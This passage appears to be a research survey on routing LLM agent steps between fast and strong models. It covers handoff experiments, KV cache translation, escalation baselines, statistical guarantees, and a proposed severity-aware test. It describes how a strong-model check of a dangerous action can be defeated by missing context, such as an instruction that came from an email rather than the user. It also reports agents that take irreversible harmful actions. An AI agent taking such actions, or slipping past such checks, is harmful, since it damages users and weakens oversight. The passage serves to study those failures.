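In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) studied handoffs between models of similar size. They interrupted a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model at 181 points across 75 SWE-bench tasks, such as just after its first edit or its first test result. The task then passed to another copy of Qwen, a Gemma model or a Devstral model, all with 24 to 31 billion parameters. Across 2,172 runs, the new model received the edited files alone or with one of three records of the earlier work: the full log, a summary, or structured notes.

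Software filled some fields of the structured notes, such as the changed files and the latest test command, directly from the log. A model wrote the others, including the remaining uncertainty, possible changes to undo and the recommended next action. The table gives the share of tasks solved, then the median number of actions and tool results the new model needed.

| What the new model receives | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
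|---|---|---|---|
| Edited files only | 46.4% / 99 | 42.5% / 49 | 34.3% / 175 |
| Files and full log | 52.5% / 41 | 49.2% / 21 | 49.2% / 73 |
| Files and summary | 51.4% / 53 | 44.2% / 33 | 43.6% / 123 |
| Files and structured notes | 50.8% / 55 | 43.6% / 39 | 44.8% / 125 |

Giving the new model any record of the earlier work cut the median effort by 20% to 59%. The full log made the first prompt about 12 times as long as it was with the files alone, but it cut the total text processed by at least half because the new model did not have to repeat searches and tests. The effect on success was less consistent. The full log helped all three models, while the gains from summaries and structured notes were statistically clear only for Devstral.

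This seems to contradict the Handoff Tax, where a strong model did best without the trajectory. The likely reason is that a model of similar ability benefits from its predecessor's findings, while a much stronger one can often find a better route itself. The prompts also differed. KC and Budathoki told the new model to treat the record as notes from another agent and to check important claims, while in the Handoff Tax the full trajectory normally appeared as ordinary conversation history.

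Devstral was also more likely to break finished work when it lacked context. At 61 of the handoff points, the files already contained a correct solution. Devstral left the solution working in 77.0% of these cases with only the files, compared with at least 93.4% with any of the three records.

### When requirements or evidence arrive later

SWE-bench coding tasks state the whole problem at the start. Ganz and colleagues also tested full-trajectory handoffs on 535 conversations in which the user revealed one requirement per turn and only the last answer was graded. For the Claude pair, switching from the fast model to the strong one recovered 86% of the quality gap and kept 36% of the savings, while switching from strong to fast recovered 31% and kept 53%. The request was complete only after the switch, so the strong model was more useful at the end.

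Some of these tests come close to escalating a single step, because the strong model wrote only the final answer. On function-calling tasks, switching to Opus for the final answer scored 70.5%, the same as using Opus throughout and well above Haiku's 57.1%. It cost $0.013 per task, compared with $0.035 for Opus alone. On programming tasks, the same switch scored 80.0%, between Haiku's 65.0% and Opus's 92.0%. Earlier turns on these tasks had already produced a draft, which may have lowered Opus's score.

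On 200 web research questions from BrowseComp, switching from Luna to Sol recovered 95.8% of the quality gap. A web page that Luna found is still useful to Sol, even if Luna drew the wrong conclusion from it. But inheriting the search saved Sol only about three steps out of 33, and the longer history made the remaining steps more expensive. Savings retention was −30.0%, compared with −8.5% for abandoning Luna's search and restarting with Sol.

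### Changing models for the last turn

In these tests, the second model often had many steps to correct the first model's mistakes. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) gave it only one turn in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*. They paired nine models in every order, with one model writing all the earlier turns and the other writing the last. Using 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks, they compared the results with those from the second model writing every turn.

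On Multi-IF, where each turn adds formatting or wording requirements, the effect of the switch on the success rate ranged from a loss of almost 8 percentage points, when Claude Haiku 4.5 followed GPT-5-nano, to a gain of 13, when GPT-5-nano followed Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the 72 pairs of different models, 18 showed a statistically significant change at the 95% level, compared with about four expected by chance. The first model's success in meeting the earlier requirements also affects the score, so the second model's behaviour may not explain the whole change.

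Most of the large gains came when a weaker model followed a stronger one, which is the reverse of escalation. Switching from a weaker to a stronger model within the GPT-5 or Claude models lowered the stronger model's score by 1.5 to 4.5 points. None of these drops was significant at the 95% level, so the study gives only weak evidence that this kind of escalation does harm.

The other benchmark, CoQA, asks a series of questions about a passage. DeepSeek-V3.2's score on the last question fell by 4.5 points out of 100 when GPT-5-nano had answered the earlier ones. The passage was still in the conversation, so DeepSeek had not lost any evidence. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that models sometimes stay consistent with earlier answers instead of checking the passage again. In the calendar task, a strong model could likewise accept the fast model's choice of meeting, even though it could see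 both entries.

### Why the strong model has to reread everything

A *KV cache* saves a model from reprocessing the history at every step. For each token at each layer, it stores two sets of numbers, called *keys* and *values*, which the model uses to relate new tokens to earlier ones.

*A Universal Context-Reuse Layer for Cross-Model KV Sharing* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains why another model normally cannot use this cache. Models can differ in their number of layers, the size of their keys and values, and how they split text into tokens. Even when the sizes match, each model learns its own way of representing text. *Unified AI Gateway* (Lu, Zhang and Shao, 2026) warns that the extra work of rereading can outweigh the benefit of switching. It estimates large savings from coordinating model choice with cache storage, based on a simulation rather than measurements.

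Several groups have tried to translate one model's cache for another. *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (2026) uses linear regression. For each layer of the receiving model, the method selects the most informative layers of the first model, removes position information from the keys, and predicts the receiver's keys and values. The regression can be fit with only 500 text samples. On four of six model pairs, the receiver kept 73% to 98% of its normal accuracy, but on the other two its accuracy fell sharply. Translation was 2.7 to 25 times faster than processing the text again.

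Translating KV caches between model families is harder. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KV Cache Translation Across Heterogeneous Large Language Models*, trained several small translators and a component that chooses among them for each token. Across Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, the receiving models kept an average of 95.0% of their normal accuracy on closed-set questions.

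Li and colleagues translated the cache of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Qwen's accuracy was 44.0% with the translated cache, compared with 45.7% when it processed the text itself, and the delay fell from 899 to 138 milliseconds. In a second test of 116 questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answered eight more correctly with the translated cache of a 7-billion-parameter one than on its own, scoring 34.5% instead of 27.6%.

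Both of these tests transferred from a large model to a smaller one, while escalation transfers from a small model to a larger one. A third test by Li and colleagues and all of Lee and colleagues' tests used models of similar size. A cache from a much smaller model may lack distinctions that the large model would have drawn from the text. The developer also needs access to both models' internal states, so the method suits models that a company runs itself. It is safer to have the strong model read the original text when it checks a dangerous action.

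### Reasoning that disappears at the switch

Some models reason in hidden text before they answer. If the software transfers only the visible conversation, the stronger model doesn't receive that reasoning. In the calendar task, the fast model might infer in its hidden text that the user organised the budget review, but write only the tool call that opens it. The stronger model would then receive the tool call without the reason for it.

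Ganz and colleagues treated this reasoning differently across their tests. In the conversations with gradually revealed requirements, they removed hidden reasoning from the earlier turns. In the web searches, they passed the first model's reasoning items to the second. The tasks and reported model pairs also differed, so the results do not show how much the hidden reasoning helped.

Developers should therefore check what their software sends after a switch, including a switch between thinking modes of the same model. They should also measure how much of the prompt the provider still charges at the cheaper cached rate. If a later step depends on a decision, the agent should record the decision and the evidence for it in visible text. Passing on the reasoning may not always help, though, because a strong model can adopt mistakes in it.

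### One check before a dangerous action

The Handoff Tax measured permanent takeovers in coding, at points chosen in advance. It found that a strong model codes better without the fast model's trajectory. That finding may not apply to a strong model that checks one payment or deletion, because it does not have to finish the task and can reject the fast model's action without repairing all the earlier work.

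The cost is different too, because a single check needs only one step from Opus. In the Claude runs with the full trajectory, Opus steps averaged about five cents each, though the first would cost more because Opus has nothing in its cache. Leaving out context to save a few cents would make little sense for the $500 payment discussed earlier, where the strong model's extra reliability was worth $10.

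Leaving out an important fact could do much more harm. Suppose the user said at the start, "Don't move anything that involves a supplier," and 30 steps later the fast model proposes moving the supplier call. STEPGATE's packet includes the current subgoal, which could be "move the meeting to 4 pm". Unless the summary mentions the restriction, the strong model would receive a correctly written call and approve it.

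The Handoff Tax and Handoff Debt both gave the second model the complete original task, even when they removed the rest of the history, so neither tested this kind of loss. In a real conversation, the user may add a restriction at any point, so copying only the first request is not enough. KC and Budathoki did find summaries and structured notes that left out a warning relevant to the next edit.

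Other omissions could also turn a useful check into a false reassurance:

- **The original tool results.** If the fast model picks the wrong meeting and writes the summary, the summary may present its guess as a fact. The strong model needs both calendar entries to notice the mistake.
- **Facts that look irrelevant.** In the spa booking described earlier, a fast model that missed the link between the water temperature and the client's pregnancy might leave out one of the two pages.
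- **Actions already taken.** Files show a coding agent's edits, but a calendar does not show whether the agent has already emailed the attendees. Without a log, the strong model could approve a second email or payment.
- **The source of an instruction.** A summary might report "the supplier call must move" without saying that the demand came from an email and not from the user.

A packet for such a check could contain all the user's messages word for word, the exact proposed call, the tool results it is based on and a log of earlier actions with outside effects. It could leave out the fast model's explanations, or label them as claims to verify, to reduce the risk that the strong model accepts them without checking. None of these studies has tested such a packet, and it would send the strong model much of the private data that STEPGATE's packet is designed to keep on the user's device.

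## Testing whether an escalation rule works

Sending work to a better model usually raises success, however the gate chooses the work. Suppose the fast model solves 60% of tasks and the strong model 80%. A gate that escalates 30% of tasks at random will solve about 66%. If a trained gate solves 67% at the same rate, only one point of its seven-point gain over the fast model comes from how it chooses tasks. The fair comparison is with *matched random escalation*, a baseline that escalates at random as often as the gate does. On STEPGATE's longer tasks and in ReDAct's first ALFWorld comparison, random escalation accounted for more than half of the gain over the fast model.

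Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) show in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* how the comparison changes with the escalation rate. They gave 250 school mathematics problems to two Gemma models. The 1-billion-parameter model solved 37.2% and the 12-billion-parameter model solved 48.4%. The gate drew ten answers per problem from the smaller model and escalated the problems whose answers had the highest semantic entropy.

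| Problems escalated | Gate | Random escalation | Gate's lead | Escalations that replaced a right answer with a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 42.4% | 39.1% | 3.3 points | 2.3% |
| 37% | 50.0% | 41.3% | 8.7 points | 2.2% |
| 56% | 52.8% | 43.5% | 9.3 points | 4.3% |
| 89% | 49.6% | 47.3% | 2.3 points | 8.5% |

The lead shrinks when the gate escalates almost nothing or almost everything, because there is then little left to choose. At intermediate escalation rates, the gate beat the large model alone because it kept some of the small model's correct answers to questions the large model would have got wrong.

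A random gate with the same escalation rate costs less than this one because it needs no extra answers, whereas this gate drew ten small-model answers for every problem. If a large-model answer costs 12 times as much as a small-model answer, the gate at its best setting cost as much as 16.7 small-model answers per problem, compared with 12 for the large model alone. With five answers per problem instead of ten, some settings cost less than the large model alone and were at least as accurate.

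### Matching the baseline in an agent

In an agent, it is harder to make random escalation use the strong model as often as the rule being tested, because each escalation changes how many steps remain. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Stop Going in Circles*, which tests a system called LoopRoute. In LoopRoute, the cheap commercial model Jev chooses each action from a list. If Jev proposes an action that it has already taken twice in the same observed situation, a stronger language model takes over for up to two actions. The researchers adjusted their random baseline until it used nearly as many strong-model actions as this rule.

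With GLM-5.3 as the strong model, LoopRoute completed 99% of the tasks in MapReader, a text game about finding and fetching objects, using 4.50 strong-model actions per task. Random escalation completed 74% using 4.63. In a cooking game, LoopRoute completed 86% and random escalation 75%, each using 4.2 strong-model actions per task. Jev alone had completed 39% of the MapReader tasks and 54% of the cooking tasks, so random escalation produced more than half of the improvement in both games, but choosing when to escalate clearly mattered too. On ALFWorld, the random runs missed the target number of actions and came within three points of LoopRoute.

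The random gate returned control after one action, so part of LoopRoute's lead could come from its longer takeovers. But in a separate test with 20 tasks per game, raising the limit from one action to two or three changed success by at most five points.

Other studies use weaker baselines. The random router in *RSI-Router* (2026) picks either model with equal probability before each step, as AgentCollab's did. If the gate being tested escalates 20% of steps, this baseline calls the strong model two and a half times as often as the gate does. Good baselines matter because many routers fail to beat them. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared routers on 21 datasets and found that several recent ones, including commercial products, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

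A gate can also beat random escalation just by picking up surface signs of difficulty that a much simpler rule could detect. On a set of generated arithmetic problems, Pishehvar and colleagues found that semantic entropy, computed from ten sampled answers, predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.830 in one run and 0.867 in another. A rule that only counted digits and operations scored 0.839 and 0.830, so sampling added almost nothing. On the school problems, entropy scored 0.871 and a comparable difficulty measure 0.649, although that measure used the number of steps in the reference solution. Tests of an agent's gate should include a similar control, such as a rule that uses only the tool's name and the step number.

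### Where the gain over random escalation comes from

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, proves an exact formula for this gain. Let a₁ and a₂ be the accuracies of the fast and strong models. Let A₁ be the AUROC of the fast model's confidence score for separating its own right answers from its wrong ones. Let A₂ be the AUROC of the same score for separating the strong model's right answers from its wrong ones. Averaged over all escalation rates from 0 to 100%, the gain over random escalation is:

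a₁(1 − a₁)(A₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(A₂ − ½)

The proof ranks all questions by confidence. A gate's advantage over random escalation grows as the fast model's errors concentrate at low ranks, and shrinks as the strong model's errors do. The formula has one term for each effect, the covariance between rank and that model's correctness. It is therefore the average, over all thresholds, of the covariance formula that Zellinger and Thomson proved for a single threshold.

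Suppose the fast model is right 60% of the time and A₁ is 0.80. The fast model's term is then 0.24 × 0.30 = 0.072. If the strong model is right 80% of the time and A₂ is 0.65, its term is 0.16 × 0.15 = 0.024, and the average gain is the difference, 4.8 points. If A₂ is also 0.80, because both models tend to fail on the same questions, the gain falls to 2.4 points, even though the gate predicts the fast model's errors just as well. Most papers report only A₁, but the gain also depends on A₂.

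Bouchard tested cascades built from eight models on five benchmarks of general knowledge, trivia, mathematics, obscure facts and programming. On the mathematics benchmark, one confidence score had an A₁ of 0.75 and an A₂ of 0.73, and beat random escalation by only 0.3 points on average. On the trivia benchmark, another score also had an A₁ of 0.75, but its A₂ was 0.65 and its gain was 2.6 points. Across the seven confidence scores, the average gain ranged from almost zero to 3.2 points.

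These gains look small beside the paper's main result, in which two-model cascades beat the best affordable single model by 2.1 to 8.2 points. But that baseline is easier to beat, because when a budget falls between the prices of two models, a single model leaves money unspent that even random escalation would use.

### Setting thresholds, and adding a third model

Bouchard also derives a condition for the best thresholds under a fixed budget. For questions exactly at a threshold, the expected gain in accuracy from escalating, divided by the expected extra cost, must be the same for every threshold in the cascade. If escalating at one threshold produced two extra correct answers per dollar and at another produced one, moving money from the second to the first would raise accuracy without increasing total spending.

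With two models, the condition becomes q − b = λγ, where λ is the number of extra correct answers that one more dollar would buy. This is the break-even point of the expected-loss rule with L = 1/λ, so a developer who sets a budget also implicitly sets a dollar cost for each error. If one more dollar would buy half a correct answer, the budget implies that every error costs $2, whether it is a wrong lookup or a wrong payment.

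Allowing a cascade to use more than two models, up to five, did not raise accuracy on new questions in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest improvement was 0.43 points. To find out why, Bouchard simulated confidence scores with an AUROC of 0.9. When a score depended only on whether the current model was right, a third model added 0.4 to 1.1 points on four of the five benchmarks. When the score also reflected difficulty shared by all the models, the benefit disappeared, even though the AUROC was still 0.9. In that case, the questions that reached the third model were often too hard for it too.

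These were single questions with right or wrong answers. For an agent, the formula would need the success of the whole run after each choice, which is much harder to measure.

### What counts as a step that needed escalation

An escalation rule's score depends on what counts as a correct escalation. Pishehvar and colleagues compared three definitions on the same 250 problems. Semantic entropy predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871 and the large model's errors with an AUROC of 0.639. Its AUROC was 0.734 for predicting when escalating would fix the answer, meaning the small model was wrong and the large one was right. Only this last definition measures whether escalation helped, and it requires running both models.

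On an agent's step, even running both models is not enough, because two different actions can both lead to success. The test has to establish how the run would have ended with the other model's action. In TwinRouterBench, Yang and colleagues approximate this by replacing steps with cheaper models and finishing the task. They sort 11 models into four price tiers and begin with a run in which a strong model succeeded. Then they work through it in order:

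1. At each step, they try a model from a cheaper tier and let a top-tier model do the rest.
2. If the task still succeeds without extra steps, they keep the cheaper tier for that step. Otherwise they try the next tier up.
3. They carry the cheaper step's actual output forward, so later steps start from what the cheaper model did.

Testing every combination of four tiers on a ten-step run would take about a million runs, while this search takes at most a few dozen. It labeled 970 steps from 520 tasks. The cheapest tier was enough for 689 steps, and 170 needed the top tier. All but two of those 170 came from 40 software-repair tasks, so the benchmark provides little evidence about hard steps of any other kind.

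The labels are estimates. The published algorithm skips any step that Claude Opus 4.6 marks as unsuitable for a cheaper model, so some top-tier labels are based on Opus's judgment rather than a failed run. Chance also matters, because four of five labelled steps failed once when Yang and colleagues repeated each step three times with a model from the right tier.

The table shows how three routers performed against the labels. A run passes only if every step gets a model at or above its labelled tier. The savings figure includes a penalty for failed runs.

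| Router | Steps passed | Runs passed | Savings | Software-repair runs failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR-KNN, which copies the label of the most similar stored step | 91.9% | 84.7% | 56.2% | 10 of 40 |
| ClawRouter, fixed rules | 80.8% | 64.6% | 53.8% | 38 of 40 |
| UncommonRoute, fixed rules | 88.4% | 62.4% | 16.0% | 39 of 40 |
| Top tier for every step | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0 of 40 |

SR-KNN's scores are an upper limit because its stored examples included the test steps. The study also has no comparison with a random router that uses expensive models equally often, so it can't show whether the scores come from choosing the right model for each step or just from using expensive models often.

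The rule-based UncommonRoute, which failed 39 of 40 software tasks when scored against the labels, solved 73 of 100 other software tasks in live runs, against 74 for Opus alone. Evidently, a model below the labelled tier can often still solve the task. However, the router spent $172.56 on the 100 tasks, more than three times as much as Opus alone. A developer who relied on the labels would have rejected it for failing tasks rather than for its cost.

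Yang and colleagues also asked Opus 4.6 to choose the tier. It picked the top tier for only 7 of the 147 software steps labelled as needing it. They used one prompt and allowed a single token of output, so Opus could not reason first, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about using a strong model's unaided opinion as the label.

### What a statistical guarantee covers

*RACER* (Hao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) starts with any router that scores a pool of models. For each question, it selects every model whose score passes a threshold, asks all of them and combines their answers by a vote. It guarantees a limit on the chance that the selected set leaves out every model that would have answered correctly, rather than measuring average performance.

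To set the threshold, the developer needs n questions for which the correct models are known. RACER picks the strictest threshold at which (misses + 1)/(n + 1) is no greater than the chosen limit α. With 999 questions and a limit of 10%, it can accept up to 99 misses. The guarantee holds for a new question, whatever the data or models, as long as the old and new questions are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. The new question is then equally likely to fall anywhere in a ranking of all 1,000 by difficulty for the router, so it has at most a 10% chance of being a miss.

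RACER also adds a "null" model, which is the correct choice when every real model would fail. If the set contains no real model, the system declines to answer. But an unanswerable question also counts as covered under the guarantee when the set contains both the null model and real ones, even though the system then answers.

The guarantee does not cover the final answer either, because a correct answer can lose the vote. On CMMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark, Hao and colleagues kept the risk of selecting no correct model below 10%, but the best accuracy after voting was about 51%. Across four benchmarks and seven small models, RACER averaged up to 62.1% accuracy, compared with 60.9% for the best router without it.

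Hao and colleagues leave agents to future work, and extending their method to agents is difficult for several reasons. An agent's steps are not exchangeable, because step 12 depends on step 11, so 100 runs of 20 steps are closer to 100 independent examples than to 2,000. The gate's decisions also change which situations come next, which is why ReDAct's threshold drifted. And even if a 10% limit held at every step, a 20-step run could still average two misses.

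A developer could treat each whole run as one example and count it as a miss if any step goes wrong. This restores exchangeability if the tasks are a random sample. But the developer would have to rerun the agent at each threshold, as *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* does, whereas RACER can test every threshold on the same recorded answers.

The guarantee is also an average over all cases. If five steps in 1,000 are consequential, a gate can miss all five and stay far below a 10% limit. A useful guarantee for dangerous actions would need a calibration set of only dangerous actions.

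### Why task success is a poor measure of safety

A run can succeed even when the agent has done something harmful. If an agent deletes an unrelated file while fixing a bug, the bug's tests still pass, and TwinRouterBench would label that step as suitable for a cheap model.

Success and harm can rise together. In the cooking game, an agent can lose by irreversibly ruining an ingredient. Yu and colleagues counted these losses separately over 100 games, this time with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the strong model.

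| Agent | Games won | Lost after an irreversible action | Ran out of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 54 | 3 | 43 |
| Jev, choosing another action when it repeats itself | 66 | 13 | 21 |
| LoopRoute | 83 | 11 | 2 |
| DeepSeek alone | 92 | 6 | 0 |

LoopRoute won 29 more games than Jev alone but also ruined eight more, probably because escalation freed Jev from loops that had kept it from getting far enough to do damage. Using a better strong model did not solve this. GPT-6-Astra won all 100 games on its own but only 83 as LoopRoute's strong model, and all 17 losses followed an irreversible action by Jev. LoopRoute escalates only after it detects repetition, so it cannot stop Jev from ruining a dish on the first attempt.

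Such a mistake counts as a loss in a game, but no similar result records it in a calendar or an inbox, so an average success rate can hide it completely. In the CASEL simulation, for example, the gate with the most error-free tasks also allowed the most severe errors.

### How many trials a rare error takes

If a gate has a true error rate of p, the chance that it handles n independent consequential steps without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the 95% upper bound on the error rate after a clean record. A clean record on 100 steps is compatible with an error rate of 3%, and showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 steps without an error. A single error raises the requirement to about 4,700 steps.

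If only five steps in 1,000 are consequential, an agent doing ordinary work would need to take about 600,000 steps to produce 3,000 consequential ones. In a STEPGATE tier with only two tasks, observing no failures would still leave an upper bound of 78% on the failure rate.

Comparing two gates takes even more trials. A study would need roughly 23,500 consequential steps per gate to have an 80% chance of detecting that one gate errs once in 1,000 such steps and the other errs twice. The trials must also be independent, and thirty versions of one payment task with only the names changed mostly repeat the same trial.

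### A test of consequence

STEPGATE's experiments came closest to testing whether a gate should consider severity, but they used two small models and very few dangerous actions. A better test would run in simulated accounts for email, calendars, files and payments, where the software can log every effect and restore any earlier state. Before any model runs, people would label the severity of each possible action, judging the whole tool call in its context. The gates would not see these labels. The test would pair each dangerous action with a harmless one that uses the same tool.

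The test would compare gates that rank steps by failure probability, by consequence and by the product of the two. It would also include a fixed rule for destructive calls, matched random escalation, and each model working alone. All the gates would use the same models, handoff and takeover length. They would also have the same dollar budget, including the cost of running the gate and rereading the history, so that no gate could prevent more harm simply by spending more.

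The test needs current frontier models in both roles, with a provider's cheap model or non-thinking mode as the fast one. Small models make many careless errors that a current fast model would not, so a gate that catches those errors may have nothing to catch when the fast model is current. LoopRoute used frontier models for the strong role, but Jev only chooses from a list and never writes an email or fills in a payment.

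For each gate, the study would report task success and, separately, the number of harmful actions executed in each severity tier. It would also count the harmful actions that the strong model introduced and the escalations of harmless twins. A total loss in dollars would be useful if the study recalculated it for a range of prices, since the choice of prices could determine which gate ranks best.

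Most trials could start from a saved state just before a consequential step and measure b and q with the reruns described earlier. At about five cents per strong-model step, the price in the Claude handoff tests, 3,000 such checks would cost around $150, plus the cost of running the fast model. A smaller set of complete runs would still be necessary, because trials from saved states cannot measure how a gate's early decisions change the dangers the agent meets later.
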